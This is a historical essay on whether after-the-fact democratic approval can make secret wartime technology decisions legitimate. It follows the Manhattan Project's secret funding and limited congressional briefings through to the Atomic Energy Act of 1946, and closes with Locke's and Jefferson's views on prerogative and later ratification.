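# Ratifying Secret Wartime Technology Decisions After the Fact

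## How the atomic bomb was built without a public decision

Ratification after the fact is the approval of something that someone else has already done in one's name. Wartime governments depend on it because they often act in secret and explain themselves later. When the secret concerns a powerful technology, the question is whether a democratic public can make the decision legitimate by endorsing it afterward. The main example is the American atomic bomb. Two presidents and a small circle of advisers decided to build and use it, and only a handful of lawmakers knew. The public learned of the bomb in August 1945, and a year later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act to govern it. The same question would arise if a government secretly developed transformative AI (AI that would affect society at least as much as the industrial revolution did).

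The example of an owners' association in a block of flats can explain three terms used throughout the debate. The association has a treasurer, a repair fund and a rule that any large purchase needs a vote. One summer, the land behind the building comes up for sale. The treasurer fears the seller will double the price after learning that forty households want it, so she tells two senior members, takes money the owners had voted for the roof, and buys the land.

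If the treasurer had called a meeting and won the vote before buying the land, she would have had authorization, which is permission given before an act by those entitled to give it. If she calls the meeting in September, after the purchase, and the owners endorse it, they give ratification. This is approval people give after someone has acted in their name, and it is meant to give the act the same standing as prior permission would have. Legitimacy is the right to decide for others. In politics it is a government's right to decide for its people, which is separate from whether a decision was lawful, popular or good in its results. The land may turn out to be a bargain, and an owner may enjoy the new garden, but that doesn't show that the treasurer had the right to buy it. People who disagree about ratification disagree about whether the September vote can make up for the lack of that right.

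### Roosevelt's approval

President Roosevelt first approved uranium research in October 1939, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a short official history (Gosling, 1999). The economist Alexander Sachs had brought him a letter in which Albert Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make very powerful bombs possible and that Germany seemed to be supporting the research. The Army and Navy first transferred only $6,000, for materials, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's account, which the Army published in August 1945.

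The serious decisions began on 9 October 1941, when Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace met Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research agency. Bush reported British findings that a bomb was feasible and discussed cost and time. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to research as quickly as he could whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production until the President gave further permission. Roosevelt also indicated that he could find a way to pay for it. The United States did not enter the war for another two months.

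Broad policy went to what officials called the Top Policy Group. Its members were Bush, Wallace, the chemist James Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army chief of staff, General George Marshall. In March 1942, Bush confirmed to the President that questions of general policy and international relations had stayed with these five (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942). They had called in one other person, the budget director Harold Smith, to discuss funds.

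On 27 November 1941, Bush sent Roosevelt another scientific report, with an estimate that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt replied on 19 January 1942, when the country was at war, in a handwritten note that began "OK" and went on, "I think you had best keep this in your own safe." Bush had not waited for the reply; a month earlier, Conant had told the project's scientists that the policy was now an all-out effort. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942.

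*The Manhattan Project* states, "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project," and treats Roosevelt's approval in December 1942 as inevitable given the steps before it. That is a fair reading of the record, but it makes it hard to say when the public should have been asked. Research in 1939 hardly called for a national debate, and by the end of 1942 Roosevelt was approving the sequel to commitments he had already made. The best candidate is probably October 1941, when he separated research from production and reserved the decision to move to production for himself. He recognized that this step needed authorization and assumed that he had the authority to give it.

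### Where the money came from

A president can approve building an atomic bomb, but under the Constitution only Congress can appropriate the money, and it does so under headings that limit how the money can be spent. The Army, which took over the project in 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan District, paid for it under headings broad enough to cover almost anything.

The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a later government history, traces the project's early funds to "Engineer Service-Army", a budget category that Congress had funded for the work of the Army's Corps of Engineers. The Manhattan District was, on paper, another engineer district, so the War Department could spend from the category without making a new request. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* congressional reporter who has reconstructed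 the episode, describes officials siphoning off money that was technically meant for other things.

As long as this worked, General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, did not have to tell Congress anything. His rule was that each person should know only what the job required. He applied it to everyone, including members of Congress, so that nobody could claim access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position".

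In early 1944, the bomb project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year. That was too much to keep hiding in the engineers' budget, so they decided that some members of Congress would have to know. They consulted Roosevelt, who told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

On 18 February 1944 Stimson, Bush and Marshall met the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, in his office, along with the majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin. Stimson described the project's history, its cost so far and the cost to complete it. Bush explained the science and the weapon's likely destructive power. Marshall described what part it might play in winning the war. The three congressmen pledged their support and promised to find a way to handle the appropriation in committee without anyone disclosing its purpose. In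 June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators: the majority leader, Alben Barkley, the minority leader, Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges of the subcommittee that dealt with military appropriations. Marshall was away, and the War Department's budget officer, General George Richards, took his place.

That made seven members out of 531. Edmondson found that they and the officials took care to leave no trace. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell his staff where he was going. Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard the word "fission" before the meeting. One of the seven let the secret slip to a reporter. Rayburn, who had seen them talking, took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter did not.

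The money now went through "Expediting Production", a heading meant to speed munitions manufacture. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, supervised it. Edmondson puts the 1944 amount at $800 million. She read the floor debates in both houses and found no questions about the item, though one senator complained that another provision did not belong in a military bill. Stimson's side had asked the leaders to hide the money and discourage discussion. Edmondson could not tell whether the leaders had kept members quiet or no one had noticed the phrase.

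There is a case for calling the appropriation authorization, though few members of Congress knew what the money was for. Both houses passed it, the leaders of both parties knew its purpose, and Congress votes plenty of money under vague headings without anyone calling the vote void. The War Department had also mentioned the project "in a general way" to the House subcommittee on military appropriations behind closed doors, so more than seven members knew that something large and secret was absorbing funds. But party leaders have no power to consent to a weapon on behalf of their colleagues, who had voted for faster production.

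Thomas, at least, saw that the arrangement would need explaining. In a letter to Groves, held in the University of Oklahoma's archive, he asked for a statement to put into a legislative history. He wrote, in effect, that people would want to know how so much money could have gone to the project without Congress knowing.

### Members who asked

A few members of Congress who had not been told about the project did ask questions. The most prominent was Senator Harry Truman of Missouri, whose committee investigated waste in war spending. In 1943 the committee decided to inspect a huge site near Pasco, Washington, where the project was building its plutonium plant. The War Department refused the visit, and Truman accepted Stimson's assurance that the matter was secret and important. When a *Washington Post* columnist reported late that year that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar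 project in the state, the Office of Censorship got the article withdrawn before it had spread far. The office had already asked editors and broadcasters not to report on atomic energy.

By early 1945 the secrecy was getting harder to maintain, as Patterson explained to Stimson on 25 February in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). The project employed 120,000 people. Members of Congress were hearing about it from constituents, including rumours of waste and expensive housing, and were growing restless because they could learn nothing officially. Two weeks earlier, the department had run short of Expediting Production money, so Patterson and Richards had asked a House subcommittee, in closed session, for permission to move other War Department funds into that heading. They said that the project was most secret, that they were working on it at the President's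 direction, that it mattered greatly to winning the war, and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far. They declined to answer several further questions, but the subcommittee showed no sign of opposing the request.

Representative Albert Engel of Michigan was harder to satisfy. He was a Republican on the Appropriations Committee who often visited military sites to look for waste, and about a year earlier Patterson had talked him out of inspecting the project. On 24 February Patterson and Groves met Engel and two colleagues, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth, in Taber's office. Patterson described the project in general terms and said that he did not know its nature himself. He vouched for it by citing the standing of the people behind it, including Bush, and of the companies that held the contracts. Engel answered that it was his duty to find out what the department was spending public money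 on. He said he had gone as far as he would go and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendlier, suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended this to Stimson because he thought it would satisfy Engel for the time being. The department had to decide by Tuesday night, because the House would debate the subcommittee's report on Wednesday. Patterson also proposed that the congressional leaders pick two senators and two congressmen, people of "outstanding discretion and reliability", to tour the main sites.

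Engel did not carry out his threat. According to the National Counterintelligence Center account, Stimson and Taber persuaded him not to object on the floor by promising him a visit to some outlying installations. In that account Engel also called on Patterson, but Patterson wrote the next day that he had gone to Taber's office himself. Patterson's version is safer to rely on for that point. In May 1945 Groves took Engel, Taber and three other members of the Appropriations Committee on a two-day tour of the Tennessee plants, and they returned ready to support the next budget. Senators did not get a tour until after the war.

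These measures hid the project from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union, whose agents were obtaining technical information from the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944 and early 1945. The size of the workforce did little to protect Congress from this secrecy. Aftergood (2014), in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, lists the project's "black" budget and its minimal notice to Congress among the practices that later secret programs adopted.

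### Four decisions

The U.S. government made at least four decisions about the atomic bomb, and someone who approves of one may reasonably reject another.

Roosevelt decided to build the bomb through a series of approvals between October 1941 and December 1942, largely because he feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable at the time, though an Allied intelligence mission found in 1944 that German scientists had made little progress. The seven congressional leaders became involved more than a year after Roosevelt had approved the plants, when the question before them was how to pay for construction that was already under way.

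Responsibility for using the bomb on cities fell to Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Stimson and Groves gave him his first full briefing on 25 April, in a meeting of no more than 45 minutes. Groves was relieved that Truman, who had investigated waste as a senator, showed no concern about the cost. Truman's part in the decision is hard to establish. Groves said in the 1960s that the President had never signed a formal order to drop the bomb on a given place after a given date. On 25 July, Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that women and children were not the target. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, accepts this entry as sincere and concludes, against most scholars, that the President misunderstood what was about to happen. If Wellerstein is right, even the one elected official in the chain of command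 had not knowingly authorized the attack that took place. Groves is a self-serving witness, and Truman may have written the entry to reassure himself, so the question remains open. The evidence is firmer for 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, when Marshall wrote a note by hand forbidding the release of another bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President".

Roosevelt began binding the country by secret agreements with allies at the same October 1941 meeting, when he asked Bush to draft a letter opening the subject with the British government at the highest level. This led to the agreement that he and Winston Churchill signed at Quebec in August 1943, which neither of them put before a legislature. Truman inherited these commitments along with the weapon, and the memorandum Groves wrote to brief him had a section on collaboration with the British.

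Postwar control of the technology was the decision that officials knew they could not finish alone, though they started early. In September 1944 Roosevelt discussed the project's future with Bush, Admiral William Leahy, who was the President's chief of staff, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. Nobody from Congress was present. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), the subject came up because Justice Felix Frankfurter of the Supreme Court, who was not supposed to know about the project, had told the President he was worried about how the government would handle it in peacetime. Bush and Conant had meanwhile given Stimson a memorandum on postwar control.

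### Asking before or asking after

In May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, set up a group to advise on the bomb, including wartime controls, publicity, and the legislation that peacetime would require. Stimson called it the Interim Committee because he expected Congress to create a permanent body once the bomb was no longer secret. He chaired it himself. The other members were Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton, Stimson's aide George Harrison, and James Byrnes, the President's personal representative, who had warned Roosevelt in March that a failed project would bring an investigation.

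The committee also discussed how to use the weapon at meetings on 31 May and 1 June. It considered a demonstration or a warning but rejected both because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and a warning would waste the shock of a new weapon. It chose to attack a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, without warning. On 6 June, as *The Manhattan Project* records, Stimson told Truman that the committee wanted the project to stay secret until after the bombing. The objections to a warning that the history lists are all military, and none concerns whether the American public had any claim to be asked first.

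In Chicago, a committee of seven project scientists under the physicist James Franck, including Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, finished a report dated 11 June 1945. Most of the Franck Report concerned the danger of an arms race, which its signatories thought a surprise attack would make much harder to prevent. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. After that, they wrote, the United States might use it against Japan if the United Nations and public opinion at home approved.

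The Franck Report gave a reason to doubt that the public would agree to using the bomb. The United States held large stocks of poison gas, and polls had shown that Americans disapproved of using it even if it would shorten the war in the Pacific. They might have felt the same about atomic explosives if they had understood the effects. This is a guess, and a weaker one than it looks, because the polls asked about a weapon that people already knew and loathed. But even the possibility that the public would refuse made it important to ask before the attack, when a refusal could still have stopped it.

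The report went to Washington, but Stimson probably never read it. The Interim Committee's scientific advisers (Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton) answered its main proposal on 16 June. They could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They also said that scientists had no special competence in the political questions. On 21 June the committee confirmed its earlier advice.

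The demonstration Franck proposed would have given up the element of surprise, which was one of the original reasons for secrecy and the main one left after Germany's surrender in May. Franck did not oppose secrecy in general. That September he told a conference in Chicago that the Army officers had been unrelenting about it, and he admitted that they had to be.

The committee planned to tell the public after the bomb was used, and work on the announcement began before the advice on targets was final. On 16 May William Laurence, a *New York Times* science reporter working for the project, submitted a draft radio address for Truman to give once the first bomb had fallen. Groves rejected it. According to the Nuclear Museum, Arthur Page, an AT&T vice president and close friend of Stimson's, eventually took over drafting the President's announcement. By July two lawyers working for the War Department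 had drafted a bill for the committee. Under the bill, Congress would set up a commission to control atomic energy in peacetime, but would not pass judgement on the building of the bomb or its use.

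## What the public was told and what Congress enacted in 1945 and 1946

Most Americans first heard of the atomic bomb from the White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945). At 11 a.m. on 6 August, acting press secretary Eben Ayers handed reporters a statement in Truman's name while Truman was on a cruiser returning from the Potsdam conference. The statement had been ready since before Truman left for Potsdam, according to *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"* (2006) in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

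Truman announced that one bomb, more powerful than 20,000 tons of TNT, had fallen on Hiroshima sixteen hours earlier. He said that American and British scientists had raced the Germans to build it and that the country had spent two billion dollars on "the greatest scientific gamble in history". He warned Japan to expect further attacks from the air if it refused the Allied terms. He said the government would keep the production processes secret for the time being, and he promised to recommend that Congress promptly consider creating a commission to control atomic power within the United States.

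On the first day, Truman reported the building and use of the bomb as already done and left Congress to decide only how to control atomic power. The public had no time to object before the bomb was used again, because the United States attacked Nagasaki three days later.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August Groves released a much longer account by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, soon known as the Smyth Report. The Superintendent of Documents put it on sale (Arms Control Wonk, *The Smyth Report*, 2011). Smyth had begun work in the spring of 1944 without knowing whether it would be published. That September Bush and Conant wrote to Stimson, urging him to give the public a fairly detailed history once the first bombs had fallen (quoted in Department of Energy, *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*). Truman made the final decision to release the report after Nagasaki.

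In 1962, Smyth recalled in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* that two groups had wanted the report for opposite reasons. One wanted the public to understand how much the bomb would change world politics and, less importantly, to see where the money had gone. The other, security officials, assumed that a secret shared by so many people would leak and thought an official account would limit what anyone else could disclose.

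Both motives appear in the opening pages. In the foreword, Groves told readers not to ask for more information and warned of "severe penalties under the Espionage Act" for anyone who disclosed or obtained it without permission. In the preface, Smyth wrote that "the ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy rests on its citizens", who needed information to exercise it wisely. He did not expect the average citizen to understand how a bomb worked, so he wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain the matter to everyone else.

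He went further in the last chapter, the *General Summary*, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces. He wrote that military security had left "no chance for the Congress or the people to debate" the questions the bomb raised. The project's scientists had debated them and passed their conclusions to higher officials. He thought the people of a free country should debate such questions and decide them through their representatives.

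The admission was frank for an official publication, but it covered less than it seems to. Smyth held that the United States had had "no choice" but to work on the bomb while Germany might be building one, so he did not offer that decision for debate. He was also writing at the end of June 1945, when he expected to hear of the first test any day and whether to use the bomb on a city was still an open question. Truman decided that question before the public could buy the report.

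### The War Department's bill

Truman sent Congress a message on atomic energy on 3 October (Truman Library, 1945). He dealt with the project's legal basis in one sentence, asserting without argument that the powers Congress "wisely gave to the Government to wage war were adequate" to create the enterprise as a war project. If he was right, Congress had authorized the bomb without knowing it and had nothing left to ratify.

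Truman said decisions about the plants could not wait. Skilled people were thinking of leaving because they did not know what the government intended to do. He asked for a commission, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, that would own the materials, run research, license private uses and enforce security rules. He also promised to submit any international agreement that required action by Congress.

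The War Department already had a bill, written by Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, the two lawyers who had been drafting for the Interim Committee. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado sponsored it. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes Truman's message as urging support for this bill, although the message names no bill. According to the same account, neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other department had approved the text before it reached Congress.

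The May-Johnson bill would have set up a commission of nine part-time members, with a full-time administrator and deputy to run the work. Civilians were supposed to hold the two full-time posts, but the President could have appointed military officers if he declared a threat to security. The commission would have had sole custody of the raw materials, plants, technical information, patents and contracts.

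May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, allowed one day of public hearings, on 9 October. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse. Bush argued that in a "nationalistic world" other peoples would want the same weapon, so the United States needed suitable controls at home. Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University, told the committee that only the military phase of the war was over. *The Manhattan Project* records that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings.

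The committee learned about the bomb mostly from people who had run the project or advised on using it, because few others knew anything about it. These witnesses had good reason to defend the wartime arrangements, and the members had one day to question them.

### The scientists' campaign

Opposition had been forming inside the project for more than a year. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that younger physicists at the Chicago laboratory organized seminars on the bomb's consequences despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. Their seniors had written the Franck Report, which remained classified for years. In July 1945 a group of scientists petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had first published detailed surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. After August the scientists could speak more openly, and they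 now had the one-day hearing to object to.

Szilard, the physicist Edward Condon and the chemist Harold Urey called the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Szilard and others went to Washington to meet a group of representatives. Helen Gahagan Douglas, a California Democrat, took up their case and said, "The American people must know more before their representatives act." May agreed to add a second day, 18 October. The printed record of both days, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1945), was 141 pages long and cost 25 cents.

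The penalties upset the scientists most. *The Manhattan Project* lists the maximum penalty for a security violation as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, while the National WWII Museum lists the same fine but five years in prison. On the second day, Szilard and the physicist H. L. Anderson warned that such a strict law would keep young people out of the field. Other critics pointed out that the bill told the commission to promote science and the general welfare but gave no one a way to make it do so.

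Their best argument was that the commission and its administrator would not be accountable to the President or anyone else. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge made this objection in a petition that Szilard gave to the committee. They added that the commission's security regulations could hide the policies that critics might want to examine. The petitioners had worked under that arrangement during the war, when Groves decided who could know what, and the bill would have continued it in peacetime with Congress's approval.

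In November the scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists, with a small office in Washington and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, a veterans' organization, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations joined the push for civilian control. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016) adds that the Chicago scientists recruited Edward Levi, a law professor. Levi objected that the bill would commit the government to a judgement about how best to do research.

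The May-Johnson bill never came to a vote in the House, although the National WWII Museum says that it "sailed through". May's committee, the House Military Affairs Committee, sent the House a revised version with a report, *Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945), that included dissenting members' views. Meanwhile Truman's aide John Snyder gave him a list of the bill's faults, including its neglect of peaceful research, and Truman withdrew his support. The public, which had learned of atomic energy in August, helped defeat the government's plan for controlling it before the end of the year.

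### McMahon's committee and his bill

The Senate took over. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, persuaded it to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy, which he chaired. Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican from Michigan, had failed to get a joint committee with the House. Condon became the new committee's scientific adviser, and its members spent much of November and December learning physics.

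The senators also heard about the bombing itself. In a transcript held by the National Security Archive, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had gone to the Pacific island of Tinian with the bomb, described the airfield on the morning of an attack, with only a few planes warming up before one took off for Japan. He asked the senators to imagine a thousand atomic bombs and an airport like Tinian's to send them from. "War can now destroy not cities, but nations," he said. He was describing Japan's experience as a warning about the next war, and the committee was not considering whether the attack had been right.

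On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill as a substitute for May-Johnson. It placed atomic energy under full-time commissioners and kept the weapons in civilian custody. When hearings began in January, Groves objected to both provisions. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, he also thought the security provisions weak and the military presence too small. He preferred part-time commissioners because he believed more eminent people would accept the post.

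Truman backed McMahon in a letter dated 1 February and published the next day, *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* (Truman, 1946). He asked for a commission "composed exclusively of civilians", which he had not requested in October, though former officers could serve. He preferred three members to a larger group. He wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium, the explosive in a bomb), with no private patents in that field. He also wanted independent research to stay free and the commission to be able to carry out any international agreement at once. He praised the hearings for helping the public understand the problem.

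### The spy case and the final votes

Two weeks later the Canadian government announced that it had detained people on suspicion of passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with documents the previous September, and the governments involved had kept his defection quiet for five months. In March the British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the Canadian side of the atomic project.

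The news of the spies helped those who wanted tighter secrecy and made Groves's complaint about weak security harder to dismiss. But the spies had worked under the wartime rules, so the case could also support the opposite conclusion. Smyth drew that conclusion in 1962, when he wrote that learning about the spies had ended any doubts he had about publishing his report.

Groves persuaded Vandenberg to propose an amendment creating a board through which the military could oversee the commission's work. The first version would have let officers look into anything they thought related to national defence. After protests from scientists and the press, Vandenberg accepted a narrower text that covered only military applications. Other amendments tightened the secrecy provisions. The committee reported the bill in April, after more than five months of debate, and TIME called it "one of the most sweeping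 laws in U.S. history".

TIME reported that the Senate debated and passed the bill on 1 June in a little over two hours. It used a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. The House took longer and passed its version on 20 July by 265 to 79, according to the encyclopedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. That version put a representative of the military on the commission. The senators, led by Vandenberg, refused to accept this in negotiations with the House, and TIME reported that the House backed down. Both houses approved the compromise on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, five days short of a year after his announcement.

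### What the Act provided

The enacted law differed from the War Department's bill on all four of the most disputed points, but on secrecy and penalties the differences were not the ones the scientists had wanted.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Nine part-time members; a full-time administrator and deputy, who could in some circumstances be officers | Five full-time members, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent |
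| Weapons | Commission takes over materials, plants and patents; Groves wanted the military to keep the weapons | Commission owns all weapons and parts; the President can order it to deliver them to the armed forces |
| Secrecy | Commission writes its own security regulations | Congress defines "restricted data", which stay secret until the commission releases them |
| Penalties | $100,000 and ten years in prison (five years in the National WWII Museum's account) | Death or life imprisonment if the offender meant to injure the United States; up to 20 years for lesser offences |

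The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material. All existing and future fissionable material in the country became the property of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to compensate private owners. The commission would also own every plant that could make such material, except small research facilities. Private firms could not build or use atomic devices without a licence. Before issuing licences for a new kind of use, the commission had to report on its likely social and economic effects and wait ninety days while Congress was in session.

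Congress defined restricted data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. The definition covered data from the moment anyone produced them, without an official having to classify a document. The commission could release whatever it judged safe to publish. It could not employ people or let contractors give them access to the data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated their character, associations and loyalty. Anyone who disclosed data without intending harm, but with reason to believe it would harm the United States, faced up to ten years in prison.

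The National WWII Museum concludes that the scientists succeeded in their broader mission and that the restrictions on sharing knowledge were relaxed. This overstates their success on secrecy. The scientists had objected to a ten-year sentence, but the Act allowed the death penalty if a jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the country. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry that the historian Alex Wellerstein started in The President and the Bomb, says that last-minute changes defeated some of the scientists' aims. The scientists did better on research, since Congress directed the commission to support independent work and distribute material for it.

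The armed forces kept a formal role through the Military Liaison Committee, whose members came from the War and Navy Departments. The commission had to consult it on anything the committee considered relevant to military applications, including the manufacture, use and storage of bombs. The committee could not overrule the commission, but it could appeal a decision to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, either of whom could take the matter to the President for a final decision.

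Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, no more than five of them from the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee, which lasted until 1977, could summon witnesses, and every bill about atomic energy went to it first. Its eighteen members had a legal right to information and a staff to study it, whereas during the war the Secretary of War had chosen when to brief seven members of Congress.

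Other members of Congress would still rely on a few colleagues for information they could not be shown. Groves had hidden the wartime money under a munitions heading, but from 1946 the commission could spend secretly with Congress's permission, because a later appropriation could set aside sums that the commission accounted for on its own certificate.

### Civilian control as a slogan

The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center summarizes the Act in the usual way, as Congress choosing civilian over military control of atomic energy, but May-Johnson also provided for a mostly civilian commission and had mostly civilian backers. Bush and Conant, who argued for the bill, were an engineer and a chemist. No member of the Interim Committee was an officer, though the National WWII Museum describes it as "composed largely of military officials". McMahon and his supporters found the contrast between civilians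 and soldiers useful because their campaign needed the League of Women Voters and the Farm Bureau, and anyone could follow it.

The Act was less civilian than the slogan suggests. Congress required members of the General Advisory Committee to come "from civilian life" but set no such condition for the five commissioners. Serving officers could not sit on the commission because members could hold no other job. Retired officers remained eligible, as Truman had wanted, and one of the first five commissioners, Lewis Strauss, had been a rear admiral. The head of the division that made weapons had to be a member of the armed forces.

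The President could order the commission to hand the weapons over to the military whenever he thought national defence required it. Truman left almost all of them with the commission. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military took custody of nearly every weapon, which did not require Congress to change the clause in any important way.

McMahon's supporters still had a real case, and Groves's strong opposition to the bill suggests that it differed from May-Johnson in substance. Outside supervision of the commission was a larger difference between the two bills than whether commissioners could have military backgrounds. May-Johnson would have provided little supervision. Under the Act, the commission answered to a permanent committee of Congress, reported to Congress twice a year, and could make bombs only with the President's express consent, renewed at least annually.

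The slogan also narrowed the debate. In TIME's *All Over Again*, a report from the spring of 1946, the senators agreed that the country should keep its atomic secret, even though scientists insisted that there was no secret to keep. The senators argued only about who should guard it, assuming that the country would continue to have something to guard.

### Which of the four decisions Congress voted on

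Congress voted on only one of the four wartime decisions, the postwar control of the technology. The Act's declaration of policy, made in the name of "the people of the United States", concerns how atomic energy should develop from then on. This was ordinary authorization, since Congress was permitting the commission's future work. It also covered future bombs, which the commission could make with the President's consent each year.

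Congress did not vote on whether Roosevelt should have built the bomb. The Act mentioned the wartime project in four contexts. It required the President to transfer the project's property to the commission. Local governments that had borne special burdens because of the project could receive larger payments. People whom the project had cleared could keep their access to secrets while the FBI investigated them. Anyone who had learned through the project where uranium lay under public land could not profit by claiming it. No clause approved or condemned the project, or protected the officials who ran it from liability. Truman's claim in October that the war powers had been enough made such a clause seem unnecessary.

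The House vote of 265 to 79 for the Act is weak evidence of what members thought of Roosevelt's decision. The plants and weapons already existed and someone had to control them, so even a member who thought the bomb a terrible mistake had a reason to vote for the Act. For the same reason, Congress's choice to take over the project, when it could have closed the plants, is not clear evidence that it approved.

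The Act's passage reveals even less about support for the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the Act does not mention. Szilard had helped write the Franck Report, which warned against a surprise attack on Japan, and then fought for a better law on atomic energy. Supporting that law did not commit him to approving the attack. The President and the Bomb points out that people often cite the Act as the only legal basis for the President's power to launch nuclear weapons, even though it deals only with who holds them. Congress left the power to launch with the President, where Truman had put it the day after Nagasaki, when Marshall forbade another attack without the President's express authority.

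The secret agreements with Britain fared worst. Congress recognized only treaties that the Senate had approved and agreements "hereafter approved by the Congress" as international arrangements, and the agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill had signed at Quebec was neither. The commission could not exchange information with other nations, even on industrial uses, until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed. These restrictions cut off Britain and Canada, which had contributed scientists and technology to the project. Congress had in effect overturned the Quebec agreement without voting on it, since neither Roosevelt nor Truman had ever submitted it.

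## The view that later approval can make a secret decision legitimate

Congress never voted on whether the government should have built or used the bomb. On one view of democratic authority, a vote after the war could still have made those decisions legitimate. An emergency may leave no time to ask the people for permission, or make asking dangerous, but they keep the right to judge what officials did in their name. If they know what happened and approve it, nobody has a better claim to settle the matter. The idea is about 250 years older than the Manhattan Project, and most of its classic examples concern officials who openly exceeded their powers.

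### Acting before asking

The English philosopher John Locke gave an early version of this view in the *Second Treatise of Government*. He argued that lawmakers cannot foresee everything a community will need, so the executive must use its own discretion where the law gives no direction, until the legislature can "conveniently be assembled". For example, the law forbids pulling down an innocent man's house, but obeying it strictly may let a fire spread from the house next door.

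Locke defined prerogative as "the Power of doing publick good without a Rule", which included acting against the letter of the law. In his view, the public good made such an act rightful, and the people showed their consent by putting up with it. If they thought the ruler had abused the power, they had no judge on earth to appeal to and could only revolt.

The law professor Oren Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, objects that Locke trusted rulers too much. The consent Locke relied on is implied, general and given in advance, so the public never has to examine a particular act and decide whether to accept it. Secrecy makes this problem worse, because people cannot tolerate something they have never heard of. The American public's silence before August 1945, for example, could not have counted as consent to the bomb.

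President Thomas Jefferson sought explicit approval for the Louisiana Purchase, at least on paper. In August 1803, after American envoys had agreed to buy the territory from France, he wrote to Senator John Breckinridge of Kentucky that the purchase was "an act beyond the Constitution". He argued in *To John C. Breckinridge Monticello, Aug. 12, 1803* that the Constitution made no provision for holding foreign territory, still less for bringing foreign nations into the Union. He expected both houses of Congress to ratify the treaty and pay for it, sharing the risk he had taken, and then to ask the nation for an additional article of the Constitution confirming an act the nation had not authorized.

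Jefferson compared the government to a guardian who invests his ward's money in an important piece of neighbouring land and explains himself when the ward comes of age. "I pretend to no right to bind you: you may disavow me," the guardian says, accepting that he would then have to get out of trouble as best he could. The treasurer of the owners' association also bought neighbouring land with other people's money. Jefferson's example adds that the guardian claims no authority he lacked and bears the loss if the ward refuses. Agency law similarly lets a person adopt a bargain that someone else made in his name without permission.

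Jefferson did not live up to the comparison. Gross points out that he made his admission in a private letter. Congress supported the purchase, but no constitutional amendment followed. In an introduction to *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Breckinridge*, David Tucker explains that Jefferson considered seeking one but was short of time and unsure it would be adopted. If that doubt is why he didn't seek it, he avoided a vote because he might have lost, and the nation, the ward in his comparison, never got the chance to disavow him.

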